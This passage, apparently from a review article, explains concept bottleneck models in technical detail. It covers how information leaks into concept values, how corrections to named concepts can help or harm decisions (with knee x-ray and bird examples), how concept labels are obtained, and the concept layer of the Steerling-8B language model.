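Mahinpei and colleagues described the hybrid concept bottleneck model, which adds unnamed values to the concept layer as a deliberate residual path. The encoder can fill these values with anything that helps the decision. This recovers the accuracy lost when the concept set is incomplete, but the readout may then depend so much on the unnamed values that correcting the named concepts has little effect.

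### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues wanted a way to detect leakage without running a long series of corrections. They defined two scores, one for each kind. The concepts-task score for concept i is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

Here H(y) is the entropy of the decision, which measures how uncertain it is before anyone has seen the concepts. The score is the extra information that the estimate carries about the decision, as a fraction of everything there is to know. The fur concept in the invented example would score 1. The interconcept score for concepts i and j is

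ICL = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ))).

It measures how much more information the two estimates share with each other than the true concepts do. Both scores are averaged over the concepts.

Parisini and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how models respond to corrections by comparing the scores with the accuracy lost under full correction. To calculate this loss, they took the accuracy of a reference readout trained on true concepts and subtracted the accuracy of the tested model after a program had corrected all its concepts. A result of 0 means that leakage did not reduce accuracy.

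A model can be accurate on test images and still make worse decisions when its concepts are corrected. Two models, one with λ set to 0.1 and the other with λ set to 0.01, classified computer-generated images of coloured 3D shapes and got every concept and decision right on the test images. Full correction didn't reduce the accuracy of the model with λ = 0.1, but it reduced the other model's accuracy from 100% to about 33%. Both leakage scores were clearly higher for the model with λ = 0.01.

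Across many models and six synthetic datasets, the accuracy lost had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.84 with the concepts-task score and 0.48 to 0.86 with the interconcept score. Parisini and colleagues report that both scores systematically outperform an older measure, the oracle impurity score. Their figures support this for the concepts-task score, but the interconcept score had a slightly lower correlation than the older measure on three of the six datasets. They also call the concepts-task correlation significant on every dataset, though its p-value on one is 0.059. A correlation of 0.54 accounts for only about 29% of the variation in accuracy loss between models, and the datasets have just three to six concepts each. The scores can help a developer choose between two candidate models, but the developer still needs to test corrections directly.

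In the same experiments, leakage increased when λ was low, when a representation could hold more information than the concept needed (such as a logit for a yes/no concept), and when the concept set was incomplete. Removing about a third of the concepts lowered the accuracy of a readout trained on true values from 100% to between 66% and 79%, and leakage rose in eight of nine comparisons.

Leakage also rose in seven of nine comparisons when the readout was too simple for the task. If the decision depends on a combination of concepts that a linear readout can't compute, joint training can lead the encoder to compute it and store the result in the concept values. This may partly explain why corrections helped Koh and colleagues' knee model less when it had a linear readout.

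Parisini and colleagues advise first training several readouts on true concept values. If none is accurate enough and nobody can supply the missing concepts, they consider the task unsuitable for a concept-based approach with that dataset.

### Vectors in place of numbers

Concept embedding models, which date from 2022, were designed to avoid that choice. Instead of one number per concept, the encoder computes two vectors from the input, one for the concept being present (v⁺) and one for it being absent (v⁻), along with a probability p̂. The readout receives a mixture of the two vectors:

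v = p̂·v⁺ + (1 − p̂)·v⁻.

A person marks the concept present by setting p̂ to 1, which passes v⁺ to the readout in full. Because the encoder computed v⁺ from this particular image, the vector can still carry other information about the image. If the fur model worked this way, v⁺ could differ between a cat and a dog, so confirming that a dog has fur need not change the prediction to cat. Developers also replace some estimates with true values at random during training, typically 25% of the time, so that the readout learns to handle corrections.

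Concept embedding models combine high accuracy with a good response to corrections, but Parisini and colleagues argue that they are not interpretable. If the vectors for a yes/no concept represented only that concept, they would form two clusters, one for yes and one for no. In every model the researchers trained, the vectors had further structure, which matched the correct decision. One drawback of putting more weight on concept accuracy was that each vector then held more information about the other concepts. On this view, correcting a concept may fix the decision without showing that the model reasons from that concept.

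### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is not always a defect. Real concept sets are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can list in advance everything a task will need. A model that uses only the named concepts will then be inaccurate, and few people will want it. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that developers need the extra information and should control where it goes.

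It calls leakage benign when two conditions hold. Each concept's representation has a part that a correction overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a residual part that the correction leaves alone, Rᵢ. R denotes all the residual parts together, Ĉ₋ᵢ denotes the representations of all the other concepts, and C₋ᵢ denotes their true values.

- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The vertical bar means "given". Once the true concepts are known, the residual parts carry as much information about the decision as the whole input does.
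- **Localisation:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The part that a correction overwrites adds as much information about the decision as the true concept would add to the other true concepts.

The cat and dog model violates both. It has no residual part, so the correction overwrites the number that contains the species information. If a separate value contained that information, someone could correct the fur concept without losing the species.

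Espinosa Zarlenga adds an endpoint loss, L_int, to the training loss to encourage benign leakage. L_int is the decision error after all the named concepts have been set to their true values, and computing it takes only one more run of the readout per example. Under idealised assumptions, including that corrections change only the named part, minimising L_int is equivalent to maximising sufficiency. If its weight grows without limit, the result is effectively independent training.

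The main test used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 concepts. Before any corrections, an independently trained model without a residual path classified 47.6% of the birds correctly. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed values and the endpoint loss classified 73.3% correctly, with nearly the same accuracy on the concepts. The hybrid model's accuracy rose as a program corrected more concepts, and after several corrections it exceeded the independent model's accuracy with all concepts corrected. Corrections barely helped the hybrid model when it was trained without the endpoint loss.

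Espinosa Zarlenga also checked whether the two models use concepts in the same way. Of the five largest readout weights for each species, an average of 4.3 were the same in the hybrid and independent models. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, while a hybrid model trained without the endpoint loss shared only 2.0 with the independent model. This is good evidence that the endpoint loss makes the readout rely on the named concepts. The comparison doesn't measure how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together, but the 26-point gap in accuracy suggests that they contribute a lot. A radiologist could therefore correct every named concept in such a model and still not know what decided the grade.

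The endpoint loss does not prevent this problem in every architecture. On a set of animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts, it gave jointly trained models with no residual path a higher starting accuracy than the independent model had. But their accuracy fell as the program corrected concepts, because each correction overwrote leaked information that the decision depended on, as in the cat and dog example.

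The paper also acknowledges a gap in its theory. Sufficiency and localisation describe the representation, but whether a correction helps also depends on how the readout uses it. The paper therefore treats benign leakage as necessary for a model to be both accurate and correctable, but not as a guarantee that it will be. It also does not prove that the endpoint loss produces localisation. It suggests that networks tend to find the simplest solution, and that using the corrected values directly is simpler than encoding the same information twice.

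### A counterexample made of coin flips

In October 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that meeting the two conditions almost perfectly does not prevent harm. The dispute is friendlier than it may look, since Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's co-authors, as is Christopher Banerji, who had worked with Parisini on the leakage scores.

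Their definition of harm covers any selection of concepts. Let S be the set of concepts that someone corrects, and let R(S) be the average decision error when those concepts have their true values, the others keep their estimates and the residual stays fixed. The harm is

η(S) = R(S) − R(∅),

where ∅ means that nobody has corrected anything. A positive value means that the corrections made decisions worse on average. If S contains only some of the named concepts, this is partial harm. If it contains all of them, it is endpoint harm.

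The proof uses a model with one known concept, C, and one hidden factor, U. Both are fair coin flips with values 0 or 1, and the correct answer is Y = C + b·U, where b is any number greater than 1. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. The residual stores only whether U matches the encoder's estimate of C, with 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. The readout combines the residual with the concept value to recover U, then computes the sum.

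Suppose b = 10, p = 0.01, C is 1 and U is 0, so the right answer is 1. The encoder wrongly estimates C as 0. The residual is 0 because that estimate matches U. The readout therefore computes U correctly as 0 and outputs 0, which is off by 1. If someone corrects the concept to 1, the residual stays at 0, so the readout still treats U as equal to the concept and now computes it as 1. It outputs 1 + 10 = 11, which is off by 10. Over all cases, the average squared error rises from p, or 0.01, to b²·p, or 1.

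Localisation holds exactly in this model. Sufficiency falls short by −p·log p − (1 − p)·log(1 − p), which is about 0.08 bits out of 1 when p is 0.01. Reducing p brings this shortfall as close to zero as we like, but a large enough b can still make the harm exceed any limit.

The harm can be made as large as anyone likes by increasing b, but b only sets the scale of the answers. The model in the example is wrong in the same 1% of cases before and after the corrections, so its accuracy doesn't change, although its errors get bigger. Relative to the variance of the answers, (1 + b²)/4, the harm is always less than 4p, so it shrinks as the model comes closer to sufficiency. The theorem doesn't show that a model that nearly meets the conditions can lose most of its accuracy.

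It does show that the conditions can't separate safe models from harmful ones, and a small change to the example makes this clearer. Suppose the residual simply stored U. Correcting C would then remove the error completely. By the same formulas, this harmless model meets sufficiency exactly and misses localisation by the same 0.08 bits, so its total shortfall equals the harmful model's. To find out whether corrections are safe, a developer has to look at what the readout does after them.

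### Harm on the way to a full correction

Few people will check every concept, so partial harm matters more in practice than endpoint harm. Partial harm can occur even without leakage or a residual path. The readout in the earlier knee example was P(severe) = sigmoid(2·spur + 1.5·narrowing − 2). Suppose a knee has a narrowed joint and no spur, and is not severe. The encoder gets both concepts wrong, predicting 0.8 for spur and 0 for narrowing.

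| Concepts corrected | Spur | Narrowing | P(severe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Narrowing only | 0.8 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 0.38 |

The two mistakes roughly cancel out. If a radiologist corrects only the narrowing, her correction is accurate, but it changes the decision from right to wrong. Also correcting the spur makes the decision right again.

The endpoint loss can't prevent this, because it only considers the decision after the last correction. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a second term, the monotonic loss. For a set S of corrected concepts and one more concept i, it is

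L_mono = average of max(0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S)),

where ℓ is the decision loss on a training example. The term is zero when the extra correction helps or makes no difference, and positive when it hurts. There are too many possible sequences to try them all, so each training step samples a few. It picks how many concepts are already corrected, puts the concepts in random order, and compares the losses before and after the next one.

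The model could reduce this penalty by distorting its concept estimates. To prevent that, the researchers used the monotonic loss to adjust only the residual and the readout. Without this restriction, the concept estimates became less accurate.

They first tested both losses on synthetic data with five named concepts and between two and fifteen hidden ones. With only five named concepts, they could check all 32 possible sets of corrections and all 120 orders. With neither loss, 84% of the orders passed through a harmful state. The endpoint loss made full correction beneficial on average, but partial correction could still do harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest harm from partial correction by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective against harm from full correction, so the two losses work best together.

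They also trained hybrid models on the bird photographs with 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. The endpoint loss reduced the average endpoint harm from 0.0198 to −0.0019, so full correction went from slightly harmful to slightly helpful, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding the monotonic loss reduced this to 51.4%, and reduced the average of the largest partial harms from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% throughout.

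Partial harm was less serious in this experiment than the percentages suggest. An order counted as harmful if the average loss at any intermediate point rose by more than 0.00000001. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right species, so a rise of 0.0054 is roughly equivalent to that probability dropping from 0.700 to 0.696. But these are averages over 2,374 test photographs, and a tiny average rise can include large harm to a few of them. Verghese and colleagues don't report how many individual decisions changed from right to wrong, which is what a person making one correction would want to know.

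Some of the measured harm may also have come from entering wrong concept values. The values came from the dataset's labels for individual photographs, which Koh and colleagues found to be noisy.

The experiments link harm to incomplete concept sets. In the synthetic data, endpoint harm and the share of harmful orders rose as the decision depended more on hidden concepts, but the largest partial harm did not. In the bird data, all three rose as the concept set explained less of the species. This is probably because a model with an incomplete set relies more on its residual path, which gives it more chances to learn combinations of estimates and residual values that a correction breaks up.

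Training with the monotonic loss samples corrections at random, whereas a radiologist might always check spurs first or check only the concepts that seem doubtful. Nobody has yet shown that the reduction in harm holds for the orders people would choose.

### Unfamiliar inputs

The experiments described so far tested models on images like the ones they were trained on. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studies images that differ from the training data. Corrections should be most useful on such images. For example, noise in an x-ray may cause the encoder to make a mistake even though a radiologist can still see the spur.

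In one experiment, researchers added speckles of noise to test images and had a program correct randomly chosen concepts. In a plain concept bottleneck model, accuracy on the noisy images matched accuracy on the clean ones once every concept was corrected, because the readout then received the same numbers in both cases. In concept embedding models, accuracy on the noisy images remained much lower even with every concept corrected. These models represent concepts as vectors computed from the image, so noise changes the vectors in ways that the readout never encountered in training, and a correction only selects which of the altered vectors to use. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. Models with residual paths have the same problem.

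A developer therefore faces a trade-off. Information that bypasses the named concepts makes up for an incomplete concept set on familiar images, but it interferes with corrections on unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a model called MixCEM that uses the extra information only when the encoder seems to be on familiar ground. It gives each concept a fixed pair of vectors, the same for every image, and adds an image-specific residual to each:

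v⁺ = fixed⁺ + (1 − H(p̂))·residual⁺(x),

and likewise for v⁻. H(p̂) is the entropy of the concept estimate in bits, which is 1 when p̂ is 0.5 and approaches 0 as the encoder becomes certain. If the encoder gives a spur a probability of 0.9 on a clear x-ray, the residual gets a weight of 0.53. If noise lowers the estimate to 0.6, the weight drops to 0.03, and the readout receives little more than the fixed vector. Correcting the concept then has almost the same effect as in a plain model.

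This depends on the encoder being less certain about unfamiliar images, as it was in the researchers' tests with noisy pictures of birds. They also recalibrate the concept probabilities after training to better reflect the encoder's real uncertainty. During training, they randomly drop residuals and add a loss term for the decision made from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone. This term resembles the endpoint loss but omits the residuals, so the readout has to learn to work without them.

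Before any corrections, MixCEM performed about as well as concept embedding models on clean images. With a reduced set of bird concepts, it classified 74.5% of images correctly, against 74.4% for a concept embedding model and 56.5% for a plain concept bottleneck model. On the same task with noise in 5% of the pixels, all models did badly, but MixCEM was right 29.7% of the time and the concept embedding model 24.1%.

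The models differed more after corrections. The researchers' minimum standard is that a model with some concepts corrected should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that knows only those concepts. A model below this standard would be more accurate if it ignored the image and used only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, MixCEM was near or above an estimate of this standard on most tasks, while the other models that can make up for missing concepts often fell below it. MixCEM missed the standard on one set of everyday objects and, briefly, on celebrity faces. The researchers suspect the concept labels caused both failures, because software generated the object labels and the face labels were subjective. MixCEM also kept its advantage on blurred, shrunken and distorted images.

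When the concept set is incomplete, MixCEM doesn't always regain its full accuracy on noisy images, because the decision needs some information that no concept covers and people therefore can't supply. People also can't correct a concept when the noise hides it from them as well as from the model. The weight on the residual depends on the encoder's own uncertainty, so if the encoder makes confident errors on an unfamiliar x-ray, MixCEM would still let most of the residual through.

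## Must the concept be supervised during training to be editable?

Most of the models described so far learned their concepts from labelled examples. Such labels are scarce because someone has to judge every concept in every image. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) counted the datasets used in 123 papers on concept bottleneck models. The bird photographs appear in 72 of those papers and the knee x-rays in six.

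A radiologist can correct concepts in an accurate network that learned from x-rays and grades alone. But developers first need some labelled examples to locate the concepts in the network, and they may have to retrain part of it before her corrections improve the grade.

### Reading a concept and changing it

An ordinary network turns the x-ray into a long list of unnamed numbers, its activations, and computes the grade from them. A linear probe is a formula that estimates a concept from those activations:

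q(z) = w·z + b.

Here z is the list of activations, w holds one weight per activation, and b is a constant. Developers fit w and b to examples with concept labels and leave the network unchanged.

In 2020, Koh and colleagues fitted probes to ordinary networks and compared them with concept bottleneck models.

| | Probe on an ordinary network | Concept bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Knee concepts, RMSE | 0.68 | 0.53 |
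| Knee concepts, correlation with true values | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Bird concepts, share wrong | 9% | 3% |
| Bird concepts, F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The knee concepts are rescaled so that always guessing the average would give an RMSE of about 1. The probes therefore found information about spurs and narrowing in networks trained without those labels, but less than a bottleneck provides.

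Even an accurate probe would not be enough for editing because, as Koh and colleagues point out, it doesn't show how to alter the activations so that only one concept changes. For example, an invented network has only two activations, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0.5. A probe estimates "spur" as 0.6·z₁ + 0.8·z₂, which gives 1, and the network computes P(severe) = sigmoid(2·z₁ − 1). The radiologist wants the spur estimate to be 0, and many different changes to z₁ and z₂ would achieve that.

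| Edit | z₁ | z₂ | Spur estimate | P(severe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Change only z₁ | −0.67 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Change only z₂ | 1 | −0.75 | 0 | 0.73 |
| Smallest overall change | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.45 |

All three edits satisfy the probe, and they lead to three different probabilities. The probe's weights reflect how the activations correlate with spurs, not how the network uses them. If a second probe estimates narrowing from z₁ alone, then only the edit to z₂ leaves narrowing unchanged, and that edit does nothing to the grade. A concept bottleneck model avoids the problem by giving each concept its own number and computing the decision from those numbers alone. (Steering a language model, discussed in a later section, runs into the same difficulty.)

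### The smallest edit that satisfies the probe

In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, a group at ETH Zurich proposed choosing the edit that changes the activations least. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Fit a probe on a validation set with concept labels.
2. For the x-ray at hand, find new activations z′ that stay close to z and for which the probe gives the values the person entered, c′.
3. Run the rest of the network on z′ to get the new decision.

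The exact form of step 2 minimises the distance d(z, z′) subject to q(z′) = c′. With one linear probe and ordinary (Euclidean) distance, the solution is

z′ = z + (c′ − q(z))·w/‖w‖²,

which moves the activations straight along w until the probe gives the desired value. In the two-activation example this subtracts (0.6, 0.8), which produces the last row of the table.

The group used a softer version that handles several concepts at once, and solved it by gradient descent:

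minimise λ·L_C(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′).

L_C is the error between the probe's estimates and the entered values. The weight λ (unrelated to the one in joint training) sets how much that error counts relative to the size of the change. A higher λ makes corrections more effective but can push the activations outside the range the network normally produces. On synthetic data, the edited activations mostly stayed within that range at λ = 0.2, but many fell outside it at 0.4. The main experiments used 0.8, so the later layers probably often received activations outside that range.

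The meaning of "smallest" also depends on the distance measure. On animal photographs, corrections improved an ordinary network under Euclidean distance but made it slightly worse under cosine distance, which compares only the directions of vectors.

### Intervenability, and training for it

The Zurich group also gave a formal measure of how well a model responds to corrections, which they call intervenability. Write ŷ for the decision before the edit and ŷ′ for the decision after it. Then

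intervenability = E[L_Y(ŷ, y) − L_Y(ŷ′, y)].

E averages over the examples and over a rule π that determines which concepts someone edits and what values they enter. In a bottleneck, ŷ′ comes from overwriting concept values, while in an ordinary network it comes from running the later layers on z′. If π always edits the same concepts and enters their true values, intervenability is the harm η from the previous section with its sign reversed.

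The score depends on π, so it describes a model together with a way of correcting it. The group's main experiments used an oracle that corrected random concepts, and a radiologist's choices could give a different score. A low score isn't always a fault, because a network that already detects the concepts almost perfectly has little to gain from corrections, and one whose task is unrelated to the concepts should ignore them.

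The measure is differentiable, so a developer can train a network to increase it. In the group's version, a program enters the true values of a random half of the concepts, computes z′, and adjusts the later layers to reduce the decision loss on z′. The earlier layers and the probe stay fixed.

The most informative test used about 54,000 chest x-rays from a Boston hospital. The concepts were 13 items from radiologists' reports, such as fractures and fluid around the lungs, and the decision was whether the report contained any finding. A probe on the ordinary network ranked x-rays by these concepts about as well as a jointly trained bottleneck, with an AUROC of 0.743 against the bottleneck's 0.744. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. The bottleneck did better on a measure more sensitive to rare findings, scoring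 0.224 against the probe's 0.170.

But correcting the concepts didn't improve the ordinary network's decisions, which is surprising because a correct list of findings should be almost enough to determine whether there are any findings.

| Model | Source of concept labels | Concepts are the only route to the decision | Trained on corrections | Effect of corrections on chest x-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
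| Ordinary network | Validation set, for the probe | No | No | No improvement |
| Post hoc bottleneck | Validation set | Yes | No | Slight gain, no effect or harm |
| Joint bottleneck | Full training set | Yes | No | Less effective than in the fine-tuned network |
| Fine-tuned network | Validation set | No | Yes | Clear improvement |

To build a post hoc bottleneck, researchers keep a trained network's early layers, fit a probe to their outputs, and train a new readout that receives only the probe's estimates.

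Fine-tuning changed neither the activations nor the probe, so the findings were no easier to read, and the improvement came entirely from the later layers. Fine-tuning also didn't reduce accuracy here. Without corrections, the fine-tuned network's AUROC was 0.808, compared with 0.789 before fine-tuning and 0.765 for the joint bottleneck. But the result doesn't show that the original network relied on these findings, because the later layers may have learned to decode the entered values from the shift in the activations.

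Results on other data were mostly consistent with this. On synthetic data where the concepts fully determined the decision, corrections helped the bottleneck far more than the ordinary network, and fine-tuning the ordinary network eliminated this difference. When 90 of the 120 relevant concepts had no labels, the ordinary and fine-tuned networks both outperformed the bottleneck because they could still use information about the unlabeled concepts. On the bird photographs, fine-tuning made corrections more effective but noticeably reduced accuracy when no corrections were made.

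Concept supervision without training on corrections did not have the same effect. When the group fine-tuned networks to predict the concepts as a side task, the AUROC for reading the concepts rose from 0.716 to 0.784 on synthetic data with a complete concept set. On synthetic data with missing concepts, however, corrections helped these networks less than they helped the ordinary network.

On synthetic data, fine-tuning still worked with only 50 labeled examples (0.5% of the validation set), while a bottleneck trained on equally few examples did worse. The chest x-ray validation set had about 5,400 images, which is small next to the training set but would still be a lot of work for a radiologist to label by hand.

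The comparison somewhat favours the fine-tuned network, because only that network was trained on corrections. A bottleneck trained with the endpoint loss, or with true values mixed in at random, would have been a stronger baseline.

### Does a supervised concept mean what its label says?

Concept labels don't guarantee that the encoder detects what they name. In the cleaned bird data, every photograph of a species has the same labels, so an encoder can get nearly all of them right by recognising the species and reproducing its labels. Ordinary test photographs can't reveal this, because they show the same species with the same labels.

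*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested this with generated pictures of birds in which one attribute is wrong for the species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators tend to ignore such requests and draw an ordinary jay. The researchers therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of the altered jay and one of a bird with a yellow crown. At each step they averaged the generator's predictions wherever the two were similar, and they averaged less as the pictures took shape. For each combination of species and attribute, they kept at most the best tenth of the pictures, as ranked by a separate model, and had people check samples. The final set has 38,400 pictures covering 768 combinations.

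| | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the removed attribute | Concept accuracy on real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint bottleneck | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| Concept embedding model | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 82.5% |

The two bottlenecks reported the removed attribute more often than the new one in the picture. This is good evidence that they infer much of the concept list from the species. Training on separate labels for each photograph didn't help, because the independent model then found only 32.8% of the new attributes.

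Bader and colleagues stress that every model did worse than a coin flip at finding the new attribute. That is a harsh baseline, because any model that rarely predicts attributes will fall below it. The concept embedding model predicted the new attribute more than three times as often as the removed one, so it must have used some of the visible evidence. Generated pictures could also confuse a model trained on photographs. To limit this, the researchers used only species that an existing bird classifier had identified perfectly in generated pictures.

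A birder can still overwrite "blue crown" in such a model, and an independently trained readout will use the new value correctly. But the encoder's estimates are less reliable, and its errors probably occur together. If it misidentifies a bird's species, it will tend to fill in that species' whole list of concepts, leaving the birder many values to fix. This could be another reason bird models need so many corrections, but Bader and colleagues measured only concept detection and did not test this.

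### Concept labels from other models

Developers increasingly get concept labels from vision-language models, which are trained on images and text together. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from three of these models with the labels that came with each dataset. CLIP scores how well an image matches a description, Grounding DINO searches the image for a described object, and LLaVA answers yes/no questions. Each cell gives precision, which falls when the model labels concepts that aren't there, followed by recall, which falls when it misses concepts that are.

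| Labeller | Birds | Celebrity faces | Computer-generated shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.53 / 0.58 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.32 / 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.97 / 0.90 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.92 / 0.66 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.13 / 0.13 |

No labeller did well on all three datasets. The poor results on shapes are surprising, since the concepts are simple colours and forms. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial images were too unlike the models' training data. They also tested fairly small, older models. They expected larger ones to do better but left them out because of the cost of running them, so the table doesn't show what the best current models could do.

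Models of this kind also did poorly on Bader and colleagues' pictures. The best of the six tested, a version of CLIP, picked the new attribute from a list of alternatives 46.8% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people and 9.3% for guessing.

Poor concepts are easy to miss because the decisions can still be accurate. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict the gender of celebrities from 39 other attributes. A bottleneck with CLIP's labels had an F1 score of 0.99 on gender, compared with 0.96 for one with human labels. But its AUROC on the concepts was only 0.68, compared with 0.93 for the one with human labels. On skin lesions, a bottleneck with Grounding DINO's labels had a concept AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing.

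In other tasks, even a low rate of concept errors can cause many wrong decisions. In a Sudoku test by Skirzyński and colleagues, each concept is whether one of the 27 rows, columns and blocks is correct, and a board is valid only if all of them are. If the encoder gets each concept wrong 1% of the time, independently, the model will reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of the valid boards.

A small number of human labels can correct much of the error that machine labels introduce. *Concepts Worth Having* used human labels for 340 images per dataset. Its method places every image in a vision-language model's internal space and uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also gives the uncertainty of each estimate, to estimate each concept from nearby labelled images. On birds, the better version had a concept F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.79 for the best bottleneck with machine labels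 and 0.86 for one with human labels throughout. On faces, it scored 0.69, which was better than with machine labels but below the 0.77 for full human labelling. Its uncertainty estimates were also much more reliable, which should help a person decide what to check, though the main experiments did not include corrections.

The Zurich group tested corrections with machine-labelled concepts. They took concept names from the language model GPT-3 and labels from CLIP for two general photograph collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Corrections improved the ordinary networks, and improved them more after fine-tuning. But the program entered CLIP's own labels as the "true" values, so each correction gave the network information from another capable image model. That information might have helped even where the label described the photograph badly.

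*Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) has a similar weakness. Its model describes an image in a caption and then classifies the caption. For images from the 20 most misclassified classes in each dataset, adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points, for example from 60.6% to 72.8% on flowers. The added concept was always the top-ranked one for the correct class, so making this edit requires already knowing the correct class. Neither study had people enter what they could see in the images.

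### What labels, bottlenecks and practice each contribute

Concept labels name a number or a direction in the activations. They can be added after the main training, and sometimes 50 examples are enough. But labels alone give no control over the decision, as the chest x-ray probe shows, and they don't ensure that the encoder uses the right part of the image.

The bottleneck makes it possible to change one concept while keeping the others fixed. It also ensures that an edit feeds into the decision, but not that the decision improves, since corrections sometimes made the post hoc bottlenecks perform worse.

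Whether correcting a concept to its true value helps depends mostly on the inputs the later layers were trained on. Independent training is the simplest way to prepare them for such corrections. Fine-tuning for intervenability does something similar for an already trained network, and it suits tasks with an incomplete concept set. But it does not turn the network into a bottleneck, because the edited activations still carry everything else the network extracted from the x-ray. A hospital that needs to know that the named findings alone determined a grade still needs a model that passes nothing else to the layers that produce the grade.

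## Can one output of a language model be revised this way?

A knee model produces one grade, so it is easy to check whether a correction worked. Revising a language model's text can mean several things that need different tests.

The simplest case is correcting a classification. A language model reads a restaurant review and estimates concepts such as "slow service", and a readout turns those estimates into a rating. This is the same approach as the knee model, applied to text instead of images, and Shen and colleagues used it to correct misclassified reviews and news articles.

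Steering a text towards a topic is different because no single text is the right one. People judge the result by whether the topic appears and whether the text still reads well.

The hardest task is to change one intermediate fact so that the answer follows from the new one. Suppose a prompt describes Einstein without naming him and asks for his first name. A model that answers "Albert" has probably identified Einstein along the way. If someone replaces Einstein with Newton inside the model, the answer should become "Isaac". If it becomes "Newton" instead, the model has been steered successfully but has answered the question incorrectly.

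### A language model with a concept layer

A language model limited to named concepts would write badly, because a sentence depends on grammar, spelling and word order as well as its topic. Concept bottleneck generative models, which date from 2024, add unnamed values to the named ones, much as hybrid models do for images. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied this idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. They work at Guide Labs, which develops the model, so the results on Steerling below are the developer's own.

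Most language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from left to right. Steerling, a diffusion language model, instead starts with a block of blank positions, called masks, fills them in over several steps in any order, and then moves to the next block. Madsen and colleagues chose this design partly because a concept usually spans several words.

At each position, the main network produces a list of activations, h. A concept module splits h into three parts before the last layer turns it into words:

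h = Σ kᵢ·Kᵢ + Σ uⱼ·Uⱼ + ε.

The value kᵢ, between 0 and 1, estimates how strongly named concept i is present, and Kᵢ is the concept's embedding, the vector the model has learned for it. There are about 33,000 named concepts. The second sum does the same for about 100,000 "discovered" concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual, ε, is what the two sums leave over.

The last layer is linear. It computes the logit of a word y by multiplying h by that word's weights, W_y, so named concept i adds exactly kᵢ·(Kᵢ·W_y) to the logit. Suppose a tenancy-law concept has a value of 0.8 and its embedding multiplied by the weights for "attorney" gives 2.5. The concept then adds 2 to the logit of "attorney". Setting the concept to 0 makes "attorney" about seven times less likely relative to any word whose logit the concept doesn't affect.

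This exactness follows from defining ε as the remainder, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concept embeddings were random. An edit has an effect only because ε keeps its old value. If the model recomputed ε after the edit, the change in ε would cancel the edit.

Whether an output can be revised this way depends on how much of the prediction comes from the concepts. Training encourages the model to rely on them by randomly dropping the residual. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that concepts make up over 84% of the contribution to each token on held-out text. Removing the residual entirely had only a small effect on several benchmark tasks, which is better evidence than the 84% figure because it measures how the model performs without the residual.

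But both results count the named and discovered concepts together. If someone corrects a named concept, the discovered ones may still carry the same misreading to the output.

### What the concept labels check

Steerling's training loss has four terms:

L = L_LM + λ₁·L_concept + λ₂·L_rec + λ₃·L_indep.

L_LM is the ordinary loss for predicting masked words. L_rec trains the discovered concepts to reproduce the part of h that the correct named concepts don't account for. L_indep penalizes linear correlation between the named and discovered parts, to stop them from storing the same information. The two parts could still share information through nonlinear relationships.

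L_concept compares the named concepts with labels. Nobody could label a trillion tokens by hand, so Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas. It collected free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into the 33,000 concepts, and trained a model to label new passages. Because a machine produces these labels, they carry the risks described in the previous section.

Each label applies to a whole passage and doesn't say which words express the concept. The training loss therefore combines the estimates at the passage's masked positions into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

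P(concept in passage) = 1 − Π(1 − k_t),

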